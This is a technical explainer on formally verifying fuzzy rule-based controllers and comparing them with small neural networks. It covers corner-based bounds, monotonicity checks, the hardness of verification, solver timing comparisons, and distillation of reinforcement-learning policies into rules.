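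In principle, the conventions do not restrict what a rule base can do. Rovatti (1998) showed in *Fuzzy piecewise multilinear and piecewise linear systems as universal approximators* that fuzzy systems of this general type can approximate sufficiently regular functions, and their derivatives, to any accuracy. But a closer approximation may need many more rules, and every added rule makes verification take longer.

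The corner argument also works if some rules are missing, as in the first car example, where two rules cover four combinations. The firing strengths no longer add up to 1, so the output is a fraction, which has the form (A + Bu)/(C + Du) when every input except u is held fixed. As long as the denominator stays positive, the fraction either never falls or never rises as u increases, so the extremes are still at corners. For gaps of at most 30 m and closing speeds of at least 16 m/s, the braking level is 0.82 at the corner with a 30 m gap and a 16 m/s closing speed, and 0.9 at the other three. Braking therefore never falls below 0.82 in this range, which proves the limit of 0.8 without the algebra.

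The choice of operator matters more. Chen and colleagues use the minimum for "and", which splits each cell into four regions, each with a different fraction.

### Properties that need no solver

Limits on the output over a box of inputs are the simplest properties to verify, but the table of consequents is also enough to decide some properties that compare different inputs or different outputs.

One of these is monotonicity, which means the output never rises, or never falls, as a given input increases. In *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015) studied it for tables that store a function's values on a regular grid and interpolate between them. With their standard interpolation method, such a table computes the same function as a complete rule base with constant consequents and evenly spaced peaks. They proved that the function rises with an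 input everywhere if and only if the stored values rise between neighbouring entries in that direction. For general polynomials, one has to determine whether the derivative ever changes sign, which can be hard to compute.

The cart controller shows why the test works. In the example cell, the output changes at a rate of −0.8(1 − v) − 0.4v as e increases. Moving from the Z row to the neighbouring P row changes the consequent by −0.8 when v is Z and by −0.4 when v is P. The rate is always a weighted average of these two changes, so it cannot be positive unless one of them is.

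Checking the whole table takes twelve comparisons, six along the rows and six down the columns. The values fall every time, so the push never shifts to the right as the cart's position or velocity does. With the faulty rule, two comparisons fail, both involving the wrong entry. A designer could therefore find the mistake without having thought of the −0.2 limit.

Once monotonicity is established, other checks become shorter, because the highest output in any box is at the corner with the lowest e and v, even if the box spans several cells. Checking the original property then takes one evaluation, at (0.5, 0).

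The same differences limit how strongly the controller reacts to measurement errors. Neighbouring consequents in the original table differ by at most 0.8, and the peaks are 1 apart, so an error of 0.05 in each input can change the push by at most 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. If the peaks are unevenly spaced, the designer has to divide each difference by the distance between the corresponding peaks.

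Many policies choose from a list of actions instead of producing a force. A rule base can do this by giving each action its own column of consequents and choosing the action with the highest score. The designer may want to prove that one action always beats another. The difference between the two scores is multi-affine as well, so it too has its extremes at corners. Suppose the cart controller chooses between "push left" and "do nothing", with these scores at the corners of the same box:

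| e | v | Push left | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

"Push left" scores at least 0.2 higher than "do nothing" everywhere in the box. Separate bounds on the two scores would not have proved this, because the lowest score for "push left" is 0.4 and the highest for "do nothing" is 0.8.

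With more than two actions, the designer can prove that one action always wins by comparing it with each of the others. Proving that an action never wins is harder. Checking the corners of a cell is enough if the same competitor beats the action everywhere in the cell, but not if different competitors beat it in different parts.

A designer can compare two versions of the same rule base in the same way. The original and faulty cart controllers differ most at (1, 0), by exactly 1.0. If the versions have different peaks, the designer first cuts the input space along both sets of borders.

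### Properties that need a solver

The corner argument depends on boxes, in which each input can vary independently, but many useful properties relate the inputs to each other. A designer of the car controller might want hard braking whenever a collision is less than two seconds away, meaning the gap in metres is less than twice the closing speed in metres per second. The border of that region is a slanted line, so the region is not a box.

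The output curves along a slanted line because of the ev term. A claim to verify might be that the cart controller's output is at most −0.58 whenever e + v is at least 1. In the example cell, this region is a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the outputs are −0.8, −0.6 and −1.0. The claim holds at all three corners but fails at (0.25, 0.75), on the slanted side, where the output is −0.575.

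A designer can still get a correct but somewhat looser bound by covering the triangle with boxes. Using four vertical strips of equal width, the designer can prove that the output is at most −0.45, and using twenty, at most −0.55. An SMT solver that handles products of variables can search the triangle directly.

Another option is to change the controller. Gupta and colleagues also describe a faster interpolation method that splits a cell with two inputs into two triangles and makes the output exactly linear in each. Linear programming is then enough to check properties with slanted borders. However, this changes the policy, so the cart's output in the middle of the cell becomes −0.5 instead of −0.6. The number of parts per cell also grows from two with two inputs to 720 with six.

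Takagi-Sugeno rules with formulas as consequents cause a similar problem even in a box. The firing strength already depends on the input, so multiplying it by a formula in the same input produces a square. For example, a rule base with one input e between 0 and 1 and the two rules "if e is Z, then output e" and "if e is P, then output 1 − e" has the output (1 − e)e + e(1 − e) = 2e(1 − e). This is zero at both ends and 0.5 in the middle, so checking only the corners would miss the peak. The output still lies between the lowest and highest values of the individual formulas, but here that only shows that it is between 0 and 1.

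The corner argument also doesn't cover chained rule bases, where the output of one is an input of the next. The second rule base switches formulas when its input crosses a peak, and that border is usually a curve in the space of the original inputs. The designer can compute the range of the first output and use it as an input range for the next rule base. This gives exact bounds if the original inputs form a box and each of them feeds only one rule base. If two rule bases share an input, the bounds can be very loose. Suppose one returns e, another returns 1 − e, and a third multiplies the results. The ranges alone allow an output of 1, but the highest possible output is 0.25.

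The turbofan model of Henry and colleagues is a chain of this kind. It estimates the health of engine parts from groups of three sensors, converts the estimates into damage scores and combines the scores to predict the engine's remaining life. To pass their tests, an estimate had to follow the health of its own part and respond less strongly to wear on the engine's other shaft. Six groups passed, and sensor T30 appears in five of them. Henry and colleagues list four candidates for formal proof: the outputs stay within their ranges, more damage never increases the predicted life, a damage score at its maximum makes the predicted life zero, and the rules cover every input. They ran no solver and do not claim to have proved any of these properties.

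Under their stated conditions, all four properties follow from the way the tables are built. The consequents lie within the allowed range and are in the right order, and every rule for a maximum damage score has its output fixed in advance. Finding an exact limit on the predicted life for a given range of sensor readings, however, requires treating the whole chain as one set of constraints, because several of the health estimates depend on T30.

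## How small is small enough, and whether small networks do as well

The corner check in the previous section is fast because the controllers have only a few inputs. With many inputs, a complete rule table becomes too large to write down, and the usual ways of shortening it can make verification hard. Neural networks are also easier to verify when they have few inputs, so part of fuzzy rules' apparent advantage comes from the problems being small.

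### How a full grid grows

A complete rule base with d inputs and k terms for each has kᵈ rules:

| Inputs | Rules with 3 terms per input | Rules with 5 terms per input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 81 | 625 |
| 6 | 729 | 15,625 |
| 13 | 1,594,323 | 1,220,703,125 |
| 20 | 3,486,784,401 | about 95 trillion |

The turbofan model of Henry and colleagues has 13 sensors, and a full rule table for it would have 1.6 million rules. A computer could still find the highest consequent in well under a second, so the data would run short before verification became impractical. The study has 7,473 records, or one for every 213 rules. The table would also be too long for any engineer to read through.

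One remedy is to group similar data points and write a single rule for each group. However, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, warn that the groups become less reliable as the number of inputs grows. (TSK stands for Takagi-Sugeno-Kang, another name for the Takagi-Sugeno family.)

### Trees of small rule bases

Henry and colleagues avoid the full grid by arranging 18 small rule bases in a tree:

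| Level | Rule bases | Rules in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health estimates from three sensors each | 10 | 27 | 270 |
| Damage scores for five engine components | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Damage to each of the two shafts, and remaining life | 3 | 64, 16 and 16 | 96 |

The tree has 411 rules instead of 1,594,323. Ernest and his co-authors used the same idea in StarCraft, where 150 rules replaced a grid of 39,062,500.

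A tree is harder to verify than you would expect from its rule count, because higher levels multiply together formulas from lower ones. Each health estimate contains products of up to three sensor readings, so it is a polynomial of degree 3. The damage scores also have degree 3. The next level multiplies together the scores of each shaft's components, which gives degree 9 for the shaft with three components and degree 6 for the shaft with two. The last rule base multiplies the results for the two shafts, so the predicted life can have degree 15.

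A single grid over 13 sensors would have degree 13, almost as high as the tree's, but no sensor would appear squared. In the tree, sensor T30 feeds the scores of at least three components, so it can appear to the third power or higher. A cubic can peak inside a box, and checking only the corners would miss that. An SMT solver can avoid expanding the polynomial by using a separate variable for each rule base's output, although the shared sensor still links these variables.

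A tree also loses some interactions between inputs, because each small rule base passes on only one number. Suppose a controller needs the total cost of two fuels, ac + bd, where a and b are the prices and c and d are the amounts. If one rule base receives the two prices and another receives the two amounts, no choice of rules can give the right answer everywhere. The total is a when c = 1 and d = 0, and b when c = 0 and d = 1, so the first rule base's single output would have to determine both prices. A continuous function cannot encode two independent numbers in one. Grouping each price with its amount solves the problem, so the designer has to know which inputs belong together.

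Henry and colleagues tried all 286 sets of three sensors for each of the ten health values. No set passed their tests for the fan or the low-pressure compressor. When they left engines with isolated fan faults out of the training data, the error on those engines was 19.59 flights, compared with roughly 10 to 13 for other kinds of fault. The small size of the sets may not be the cause, since the researchers suspect that the engine's control system hides the wear by holding the fan speed steady in cruise.

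The nearest neural network in the comparison has 10,631 parameters and an error of 8.20 flights, while the tree has 333 parameters and an error of 11.51. The two models use different features and cap long lifetimes differently, so the gap only roughly indicates how much accuracy is lost by using the tree. Some of the tree's error also comes from a separate decision to fix the damage scores in advance so that they keep their meaning. In a test on engines with several faults, training the damage-score level for accuracy instead reduced the error from 8.07 to 6.78 flights.

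Henry and colleagues argue that their tree belongs to a class of models for which proofs are possible, unlike an unconstrained network with a million parameters. The network with 10,631 parameters is a fairer comparison. It is slightly smaller than the ACAS Xu networks that Reluplex was built to verify, and it predicts remaining life more accurately than the tree.

### Why a short list of rules can be hard to check

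A designer can also avoid the full grid by writing only the rules that matter, each with conditions on two or three inputs. This does not guarantee an easy check either, because the 3SAT puzzle, which Sälzer and Lange turned into a neural network, can also be turned into a short list of fuzzy rules.

Give each variable in the puzzle an input between 0 and 1. For an input x, "high" holds to degree x and "low" to degree 1 − x. Each clause becomes a rule that fires when the clause is violated. The clause "A or not B or C" is violated when A is false, B is true and C is false, so its rule is the first of these:

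- If a is low, b is high and c is low, then output 1.
- In every case, output 0.

The second is a default rule, which the list needs only once. It has no conditions, so its firing strength is always 1. The output is S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the firing strengths of all the clause rules, so it is zero exactly when no clause rule fires.

The output can reach 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. When every input is 0 or 1, S is the number of violated clauses, so a solution gives an output of 0. Conversely, if any inputs, including fractions, give an output of 0, then the product in each clause rule must be 0. A product is 0 only if one of its factors is 0, so each clause must have an input at exactly 0 or 1 that satisfies it. Rounding all the other inputs to 0 or 1 leaves these inputs unchanged and gives a solution to the puzzle.

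Allowing the verifier a small tolerance does not help. S is linear in each input separately, so fractional inputs can be moved to 0 or 1, one at a time, without increasing S. If the puzzle has no solution, S is at least 1 wherever all the inputs are 0 or 1, and therefore everywhere, so the output never falls below 0.5. For example, three variables allow eight different three-variable clauses, and every assignment of true and false violates exactly one of them. If the puzzle contains all eight, S is 1 and the output is 0.5 for every input, including fractional ones.

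Finding an input that violates an output bound is NP-hard for these rule bases, as it is for ReLU networks, even though no rule has more than three conditions and every consequent is 0 or 1. A fast method for deciding whether the output always stays above 0.25 would also solve every 3SAT problem quickly.

A puzzle with 100 variables and 410 clauses would produce 411 rules, as many as the turbofan tree has. A full grid for the same inputs would have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) rules. The corner check is quick relative to the size of a complete table because the table has a row for every corner. A short list leaves out most of those rows, but the number of corners stays the same. Modern solvers can settle many puzzles of this size quickly, so a particular rule base may still be easy to verify.

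Trees of complete tables can encode the puzzle too. For each clause, a table with three inputs and eight rules calculates how strongly the inputs violate that clause. Tables with four rules then combine these results in pairs, with a consequent of 0 if both inputs are low and 1 otherwise. Every table follows the conventions from the previous section, but the final output reaches 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. The difficulty comes from variables that appear in several clauses, just as T30 appears in several health estimates. The number of shared inputs in a tree can therefore matter more than the number of rules.

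### Networks of the same size

For a fair comparison, a rule base needs a network of similar size. A ReLU network with d inputs, one hidden layer of n units and one output has (d + 2)n + 1 adjustable numbers. The table below pairs each rule base from the previous section with a network that has exactly as many adjustable numbers as the rule base has consequents:

| Inputs | Rules | Cells | Hidden units in the network | Linear pieces, at most |
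|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 49 | 36 | 12 | 79 |
| 4 | 625 | 256 | 104 | 4,785,691 |
| 6 | 729 | 64 | 91 | 715,866,698 |

Both kinds of controller are trivial to check when they have two inputs. With six inputs, the rule base has far fewer pieces than the network, because many rules share the same borders, while the network's slanted borders cross each other in many more places.

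These figures exaggerate the difference in verification time, because the last column is an upper limit and bound propagation often rules out most of the pieces. A rule base with few pieces is also less flexible, so a smaller network might perform the same task equally well.

### Fuzzy systems that are also neural networks

The cells in the table depend on triangular membership functions. Many trained rule bases instead use Gaussian membership functions, bell curves of the form exp(−(x − c)²/(2σ²)) with centre c and width σ. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) uses them because they allow computational shortcuts when there are many inputs.

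Some Gaussian rule bases are neural networks under another name. In a radial basis function network, each unit has a centre and responds more strongly the closer the input is to it. Wu and colleagues report a result by Jang and Sun that such a network computes exactly the same function as a Takagi-Sugeno rule base under five conditions:

- The network has one unit for each rule.
- Every consequent is a constant.
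- The membership functions within each rule are Gaussians of the same width.
- The firing strength is the product of the degrees.
- Both systems combine their results in the same way, by a weighted average or a weighted sum.

The reason is that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Multiplying the degrees for two inputs adds (x₁ − c₁)² and (x₂ − c₂)², which gives the squared distance from the centre. According to Wu and colleagues, Hunt and co-workers later used a more general kind of network to extend the equivalence to rules with formulas as consequents and different widths for different inputs.

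Even two fuzzy rules can be equivalent to a sigmoid unit in a neural network. If the rules have centres 0 and 1, consequents 0 and 1, and Gaussian membership curves of width σ, their weighted average simplifies to the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/(2σ²))).

Gaussian rules lose the main advantage described in the previous section. A Gaussian never reaches zero, so every rule fires for every input, and the input space has no cells where the formula simplifies. The output's extremes can also lie between the rule centres. For example, three rules with centres at 0, 0.5 and 1, a width of 0.25 and consequents of 0, 1 and 0.5 give an output of 0.84 at the middle centre but 0.85 at x = 0.55. A verifier has to handle the same exponential functions that make exact verification of sigmoid networks an open problem. Engineers who want an easy proof should therefore choose the shape of the membership functions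 before training.

### Networks designed for verification

Engineers can also design a neural network to be easy to verify. Tian, Zhi and colleagues did this in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023). They divided the range of possible states into boxes and trained a network to choose one linear formula for each box. After training, they extracted the formulas and discarded the network. In one of their examples, the controller outputs −0.275 − 1.888x₁ − 1.934x₂ whenever x₁ is between 0 and 2 and x₂ is between −2 and 0.

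This is a Takagi-Sugeno rule whose conditions hold either fully or not at all. Without gradual blending, the output inside each box is linear, so its extremes are at the corners, but the output can jump at the borders between boxes. Even so, these controllers performed about as well as ordinary networks in tests with random noise added to the state.

Linear formulas also needed far fewer boxes than constant outputs. A controller that balances a pole on a cart needed 16 boxes with linear formulas and 254 with constants. A quadrotor controller with 12 state variables needed only one linear formula, compared with 412 constants. The corner check for gradual rules requires constant consequents, so rule bases that rely on it may need many more rules.

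Tian and colleagues verified closed-loop behaviour for all 26 combinations of task and network that they tried. Polar, a verifier for ordinary neural controllers, succeeded on 20. Another, Verisig 2.0, succeeded on 9 and could not handle ReLU networks. The largest speedup was about 438 times, on a task with three state variables and an ordinary network of four hidden layers with 200 units each:

| Controller and verifier | Processor cores | Time |
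|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 1 | 3.3 s |
| Ordinary network, Polar | 1 | 157 s |
| Ordinary network, Verisig 2.0 | 20 | 191 s |
| Ordinary network, Verisig 2.0 | 1 | 1,443 s |

The well-known speedup factor therefore depends on the slower verifier running on a single core. The linear formulas were about 48 times as fast as Polar, but only 1.4 to 4.7 times as fast on the four tasks where Tian and colleagues tried small ReLU networks, with two layers of 20 units. Polar needed 2 to 8 seconds for these.

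All three methods used the same software, Flow*, to follow the environment's motion, which makes the comparison fairer than one between entirely different tools. But the controllers were trained separately and sometimes took different routes to the goal. Using a network with hundreds of units also makes the task look harder than it is if one linear formula can fly a quadrotor.

Verifiers for ordinary networks have improved since the 2023 tests, when Polar and Verisig 2.0 reached the two-hour limit after only two steps of the quadrotor task, with a network of three layers of 64 units. At ARCH-COMP in 2026, CORA verified a different quadrotor controller with a network of the same size.

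### Timing comparisons and their problems

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for distilling a neural policy into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. VIPER produced a 769-node tree that played the video game Pong perfectly, using numbers such as the ball's position and speed instead of the screen image.

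They then measured robustness at five randomly chosen states, meaning how far the inputs could change before the action changed. Verifying the tree took just under 2.9 seconds per state. For a separately trained neural network, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Reluplex also measured the distance only to within 0.1, while the method for trees was accurate to within 0.00001.

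Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that such timings compare software as well as policies. A slow network verifier could make networks look harder to verify than they are. In their experiment, they used the same verifier for linear policies and for ReLU networks from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16. They generated 500 random questions for each of four simulated robots and timed the cases in which the verifier proved that no violation existed. Larger networks took longer, but average times stayed below about two seconds. They left out decision trees because those would have required different software.

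The objection casts doubt on the size of the gap that Bastani and colleagues measured, but there is good reason to expect a gap. The inputs that reach each leaf of a decision tree form a box. Finding the distance from a state to a box takes a few subtractions, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of leaves. A larger tree in the same study, with 7,967 nodes, had about ten times as many nodes as the VIPER tree and took 36 to 40 seconds, about thirteen times as long. No comparable guarantee on how the work grows is known for ReLU networks.

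Fuzzy rule bases share only part of this advantage. Because they blend their rules, the regions where they choose each action can have curved borders. With triangular membership functions, a verifier can still compare the actions' scores at the corners, but this is practical only with few inputs.

*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, presented by Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues at a 2026 symposium, compares ordinary neural policies with formula neural networks. It abbreviates the latter as "FNNs", which often means "fuzzy neural networks", so the study can easily be mistaken for a test of fuzzy rules. The inputs to a formula neural network are true-or-false statements, such as "y is at most 5". Its hidden units combine them with "and" or "or", and a final layer adds up the results to give each action a score. It works like a rule base whose conditions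 are never partly true.

The researchers trained these policies to imitate neural networks on 26 planning problems, such as stacking blocks and driving a truck along an icy road. They then checked whether any run could reach an unsafe state before reaching the goal, with a limit of 24 hours per problem. They trained one group to copy the network's chosen actions and the other to copy its scores for all actions:

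| Policy | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural networks | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula networks copying actions | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula networks copying scores | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Far more checks finished for the formula networks, but most of the additional answers were counterexamples, and neither group had more policies proved safe than the original networks. Ordinary simulation had already found an unsafe run for 18 of the 21 networks whose checks did not finish. Verification was much faster for some of the safe policies, however, and in one case took 43 seconds for the formula network and 22,528 seconds for the original.

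Shorter rules helped more checks finish. The formula networks in the results above use statements taken from the description of each problem. When Putrich and colleagues instead gave every possible value of a variable its own input, the average rule for the policies that copied scores grew from 8 conditions to 65, and the number of unfinished checks rose from 10 to 21. The score-copying policies in the table also performed worse, reaching their goals in 57% of runs, compared with 83% for the original networks and 82% for the policies that copied actions.

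The comparison favours the formula networks in one respect. For each problem, the researchers trained several formula networks and reported the one with the best verification result, but used only one version of the original network. They also verified the formula networks with Z3, a general-purpose solver, and the originals with Marabou, which is specialised for neural networks. Using different solvers leaves the objection of Kohler and colleagues unanswered, although Z3 is unlikely to have given the formula networks an unfair advantage.

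None of these studies compares a fuzzy rule base with a neural network of similar size that performs the task equally well. A useful experiment would train both on the same task, reduce each to the smallest version that still performs adequately, and verify the same properties for both. Z3 can handle both ReLU units and products of variables, so it could check both policies. A second run with the best specialised tool for each would show whether the choice of solver changes the result.

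## Obtaining a small rule base

Engineers can obtain a small rule base by distilling a neural policy into rules or by training the rules on the task itself. Distillation leaves the difficult task of finding a good strategy to a neural network, so the rules only have to copy it. The network can also label as many states as the engineers want with very little computation. Direct training produces rules that are themselves the controller, so a proof about them doesn't also have to show that they imitate a network accurately. However, researchers have often struggled to train small rule bases from rewards alone.

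### Distillation step by step

The toy car network is simple enough to distil by hand. Suppose the surrogate has two terms for each input and a rule for all four combinations. At each corner of the input range only one rule fires, so its consequent can simply be the network's output there:

| | Closing speed is low | Closing speed is high |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap is short** | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| **Gap is long** | 0.40 | 0.64 |

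The surrogate's braking level is 0.64 − 0.24x₁ + 0.36x₂ − 0.12x₁x₂. Its largest difference from the network's braking level is 0.03, at a gap of 50 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s. The earlier pair of car rules was off by 0.3 at one corner of the input range.

With many inputs there are too many corners, and some of them are states that never occur. Researchers therefore usually work from recorded states:

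1. Run the original policy in a simulator and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the original policy's action, or with its scores for all actions.
3. Choose the membership functions, often by grouping similar states into clusters and writing one rule per cluster.
4. Fit the consequents to the labels by regression.
5. Merge membership functions that are nearly identical, and remove conditions or rules that hardly matter.
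6. Run the surrogate, label the states that it visits, and fit it again.

The fourth step is easy if the membership functions are fixed. The output is then a sum of unknown consequents, each multiplied by a known number, so ordinary linear regression can find the consequents.

The choice of states matters more. If the engineers record only close encounters, with gaps of at most 30 m and closing speeds of at least 16 m/s, the "long and low" rule's firing strength never exceeds 0.06. Changing its consequent from 0.4 to 0.1 would then alter the output by at most 0.018, so the data give the regression very little information about the right value.

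*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) takes training samples from the entire state space instead of recorded runs. This covers rare states, but the number of samples needed for good coverage grows quickly with the number of inputs.

### Why the surrogate has to visit its own states

A surrogate trained only on the original policy's runs can fail after one small mistake, because the mistake leads to a state that the original policy would not have reached. The surrogate has had no training in that state, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

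*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction as the input for the next. One mistake makes all the following predictions wrong until a second mistake cancels it. If the program errs 0.1% of the time on correct inputs, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not carry forward.

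More generally, suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the surrogate disagrees with the original policy in a fraction ε of the states the original visits. Over T steps, the surrogate's total cost can exceed the original's by up to T²ε. If ε is instead measured over the states the surrogate visits, the limit is uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original policy takes over afterwards. For 100 steps and a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the two limits are 10 and 0.1u. The second is much lower if the original policy can recover quickly from a mistake. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u may be as large as 100, which makes the two limits equal.

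Ross and colleagues built DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) on this result. The first surrogate is trained on the original policy's runs. In each later round, the current surrogate controls the system while the original policy only labels each state. DAgger adds these labeled states to the earlier ones and trains a new surrogate on all of them. It finally keeps the surrogate that does best in validation. Early surrogates can reach irrelevant states, so the original policy may make some of the decisions at first, but giving the surrogate full control after the first round often worked best.

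After enough rounds, at least one surrogate's average error on the states it visits is close to the lowest error that any rule base of the chosen form could achieve on the collected states. If four rules are too few to copy the policy, more rounds will not help. The proof also assumes that the training problem is convex, so that any local optimum is also a global one. Least-squares regression satisfies this assumption when the membership functions are fixed, but generally not when they are tuned as well.

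DAgger treats every wrong action as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues show that this can be misleading, using the example of an agent in a corridor. The best reward is behind an exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller reward is at the right end. A surrogate that always goes left earns nothing because it walks past the exit, even though that is the only place on its route where it disagrees with the original policy. One that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

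Their method, VIPER, therefore weights each state by the expected future reward of the best action minus that of the worst. If the best and worst actions are worth 10 and 9.9 points, the weight is 0.1. If they are worth 10 and 2, the weight is 8, and VIPER picks that state for the training data 80 times as often. If the original policy gives only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities in place of expected rewards.

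The weights focus a small surrogate on the decisions that matter. VIPER needed a tree of 127 nodes to score 20 of the 21 possible points in Pong, while DAgger needed 3,459 nodes. Regression for fuzzy consequents could use the same weights, but neither fuzzy distillation study below does.

### Two to six rules for simple tasks

In *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022) distilled deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. The networks had 64 hidden units and controlled three standard simulations: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander).

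They clustered the original policy's states and scores to get the first set of rules, with Gaussian membership functions and constant consequents. They then let the surrogate choose the actions, apart from occasional random ones, and trained it to match the network's scores in the states it reached. Each condition had an importance weight, applied as an exponent to its degree, so a weight of 0 removed the condition. After training, they merged membership functions that overlapped by more than 95% and deleted conditions with weights below 0.01.

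They ran the distillation 50 times for each task and plotted the rewards but did not list the scores. They report that two rules nearly matched the original in CartPole and MountainCar. In LunarLander, four rules matched it in about half of the runs, and six did so more consistently. They also trained fuzzy controllers directly with the same Q-learning algorithm, but none learned a satisfactory policy on any task, even with two or three times as many rules and more than three times as much training.

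The MountainCar surrogate uses only the car's velocity, and its whole rule table fits in two rows:

| Direction of travel | Push left | No push | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.61 | 0.47 | −9.53 |
| Right | −0.42 | −0.50 | 2.62 |

"No push" has a lower score than "push left" in both rows, so its weighted average is lower at every velocity and the surrogate never chooses it. The proof works even for Gaussian membership functions because both actions use the same firing strengths.

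### The Lunar Lander study

Araballi, Khan and Mohan (2026), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules*, distilled a policy for the continuous-action version of Lunar Lander. The policy receives eight numbers: the lander's two position coordinates, two velocities, angle, angular velocity and the contact signals from its two legs. It outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the side thrusters. The original network had two layers of 64 tanh units and earned rewards above 200.

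They recorded 5,000 states and actions from this network's runs and used 80% of them for training. K-means clustering, which assigns each state to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, produced one rule per cluster. Each rule has eight membership functions, one per input, and its firing strength is the product of the eight membership degrees. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, then fitted a linear formula for each action in each rule, giving more weight to states where the rule fired strongly. They call the result a hierarchical Takagi-Sugeno-Kang classifier system because it is trained in two stages, though the finished controller has a single layer of rules.

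These are the averages over five random seeds, with each mean squared error converted to its square root:

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Root-mean-square error | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 triangular rules | 97.83% | 0.026 | not given |
| 8 triangular rules | 95.83% | 0.034 | not given |
| 16 triangular rules | 81.48% | 0.073 | 1.05 |
| 16 Gaussian rules | 81.38% | 0.061 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree with 16 leaves | 60.14% | 0.086 | 1.32 |
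| Network with 32 ReLU units | 96.84% | 0.040 | 0.55 |

Fidelity here means "action-matching accuracy", the percentage of states in which the surrogate's action matches the original's. Two continuous actions almost never match exactly, so the measure needs a tolerance, and Araballi and colleagues do not give one. The tree's typical error is only 18% larger than that of the 16 triangular rules, but their fidelities are 21 points apart. A different tolerance could make the fidelity gap much larger or smaller.

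The tree was also at a disadvantage unrelated to fuzziness, because its leaves are constants while each rule has a linear formula for each action. A tree with linear formulas in its leaves, which Bastani and colleagues used for one of their controllers, would be a fairer comparison.

Triangular and Gaussian rules have nearly the same fidelity, but the Gaussian rules have smaller errors on the other two measures. The researchers prefer triangles because fewer rules fire at once. They measure this by dividing each rule's firing strength by the total, squaring the results and adding them up, which gives 1 if a single rule fires. The average is 0.814 for triangles and 0.723 for Gaussians. Their worked example gives 0.89 for firing strengths of about 0.7 and 0.28, but the formula gives about 0.59.

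Surprisingly, fidelity falls as the number of rules rises. The researchers think the original policy has only a few modes of behaviour, which sixteen clusters split unnecessarily. But a larger rule base does not have to be less accurate. If every rule had the same linear formula, the blend would equal that formula for any number of rules. The training method may contribute to the drop in fidelity, because it fits each rule separately and never minimises the error of the blended output. Testing a single rule would have shown how much of the policy one linear formula can copy.

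All the training states came from the original network's runs, without a DAgger loop. The last column of the table comes from ten runs in which each surrogate controlled the lander itself. It uses dynamic time warping, which compares two runs while allowing one to lag behind the other. By this measure, the surrogates followed roughly similar paths, but the paper gives no landing scores for them.

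They claim that verifying a full neural network is intractable while verifying a compact fuzzy rule base is feasible, and that SMT solvers or model checkers could prove safety properties. They did not run any solver and list formal verification as future work. The claim about networks is too strong here, since CORA has proved closed-loop properties of controllers with two layers of 64 units.

They also suggest that experts can find unsafe rules by reading them, and report finding none. But two published rules describe side thrusts of opposite sign, 0.71 and −1.74, as pushes to the right, and −1.74 is also outside the allowed range. A solver would not correct the description, but it would use the actual signs and limits.

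### Training the rules directly

Direct training has a long history, but many of the methods need substantial human input. According to *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks*, early fuzzy reinforcement learning relied on experts to supply the membership functions and rules, and some later methods still needed the number of rules in advance. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2018), in *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming*, describe a method that selects the inputs, the number of rules and all the parameters together. They tested it on a simulated industrial benchmark.

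Genetic methods do not need gradients or labelled actions. They represent a controller as a string of numbers, such as the nine consequents of the cart controller followed by the positions of its triangles. The algorithm tests a population of strings in simulation, then recombines and randomly changes the best ones to produce the next generation.

A genetic fuzzy tree applies this to several connected rule bases at once. Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch (2015) introduced the technique in *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control*, using it to control a simulated squadron of unmanned combat aircraft that had to avoid enemy defences and ration its missiles and laser power. They divided the problem among small rule bases and tuned all the rules and membership functions together, so each part adapted to the others. They report that the finished controllers,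 which were deterministic, consistently completed missions they had not been trained on.

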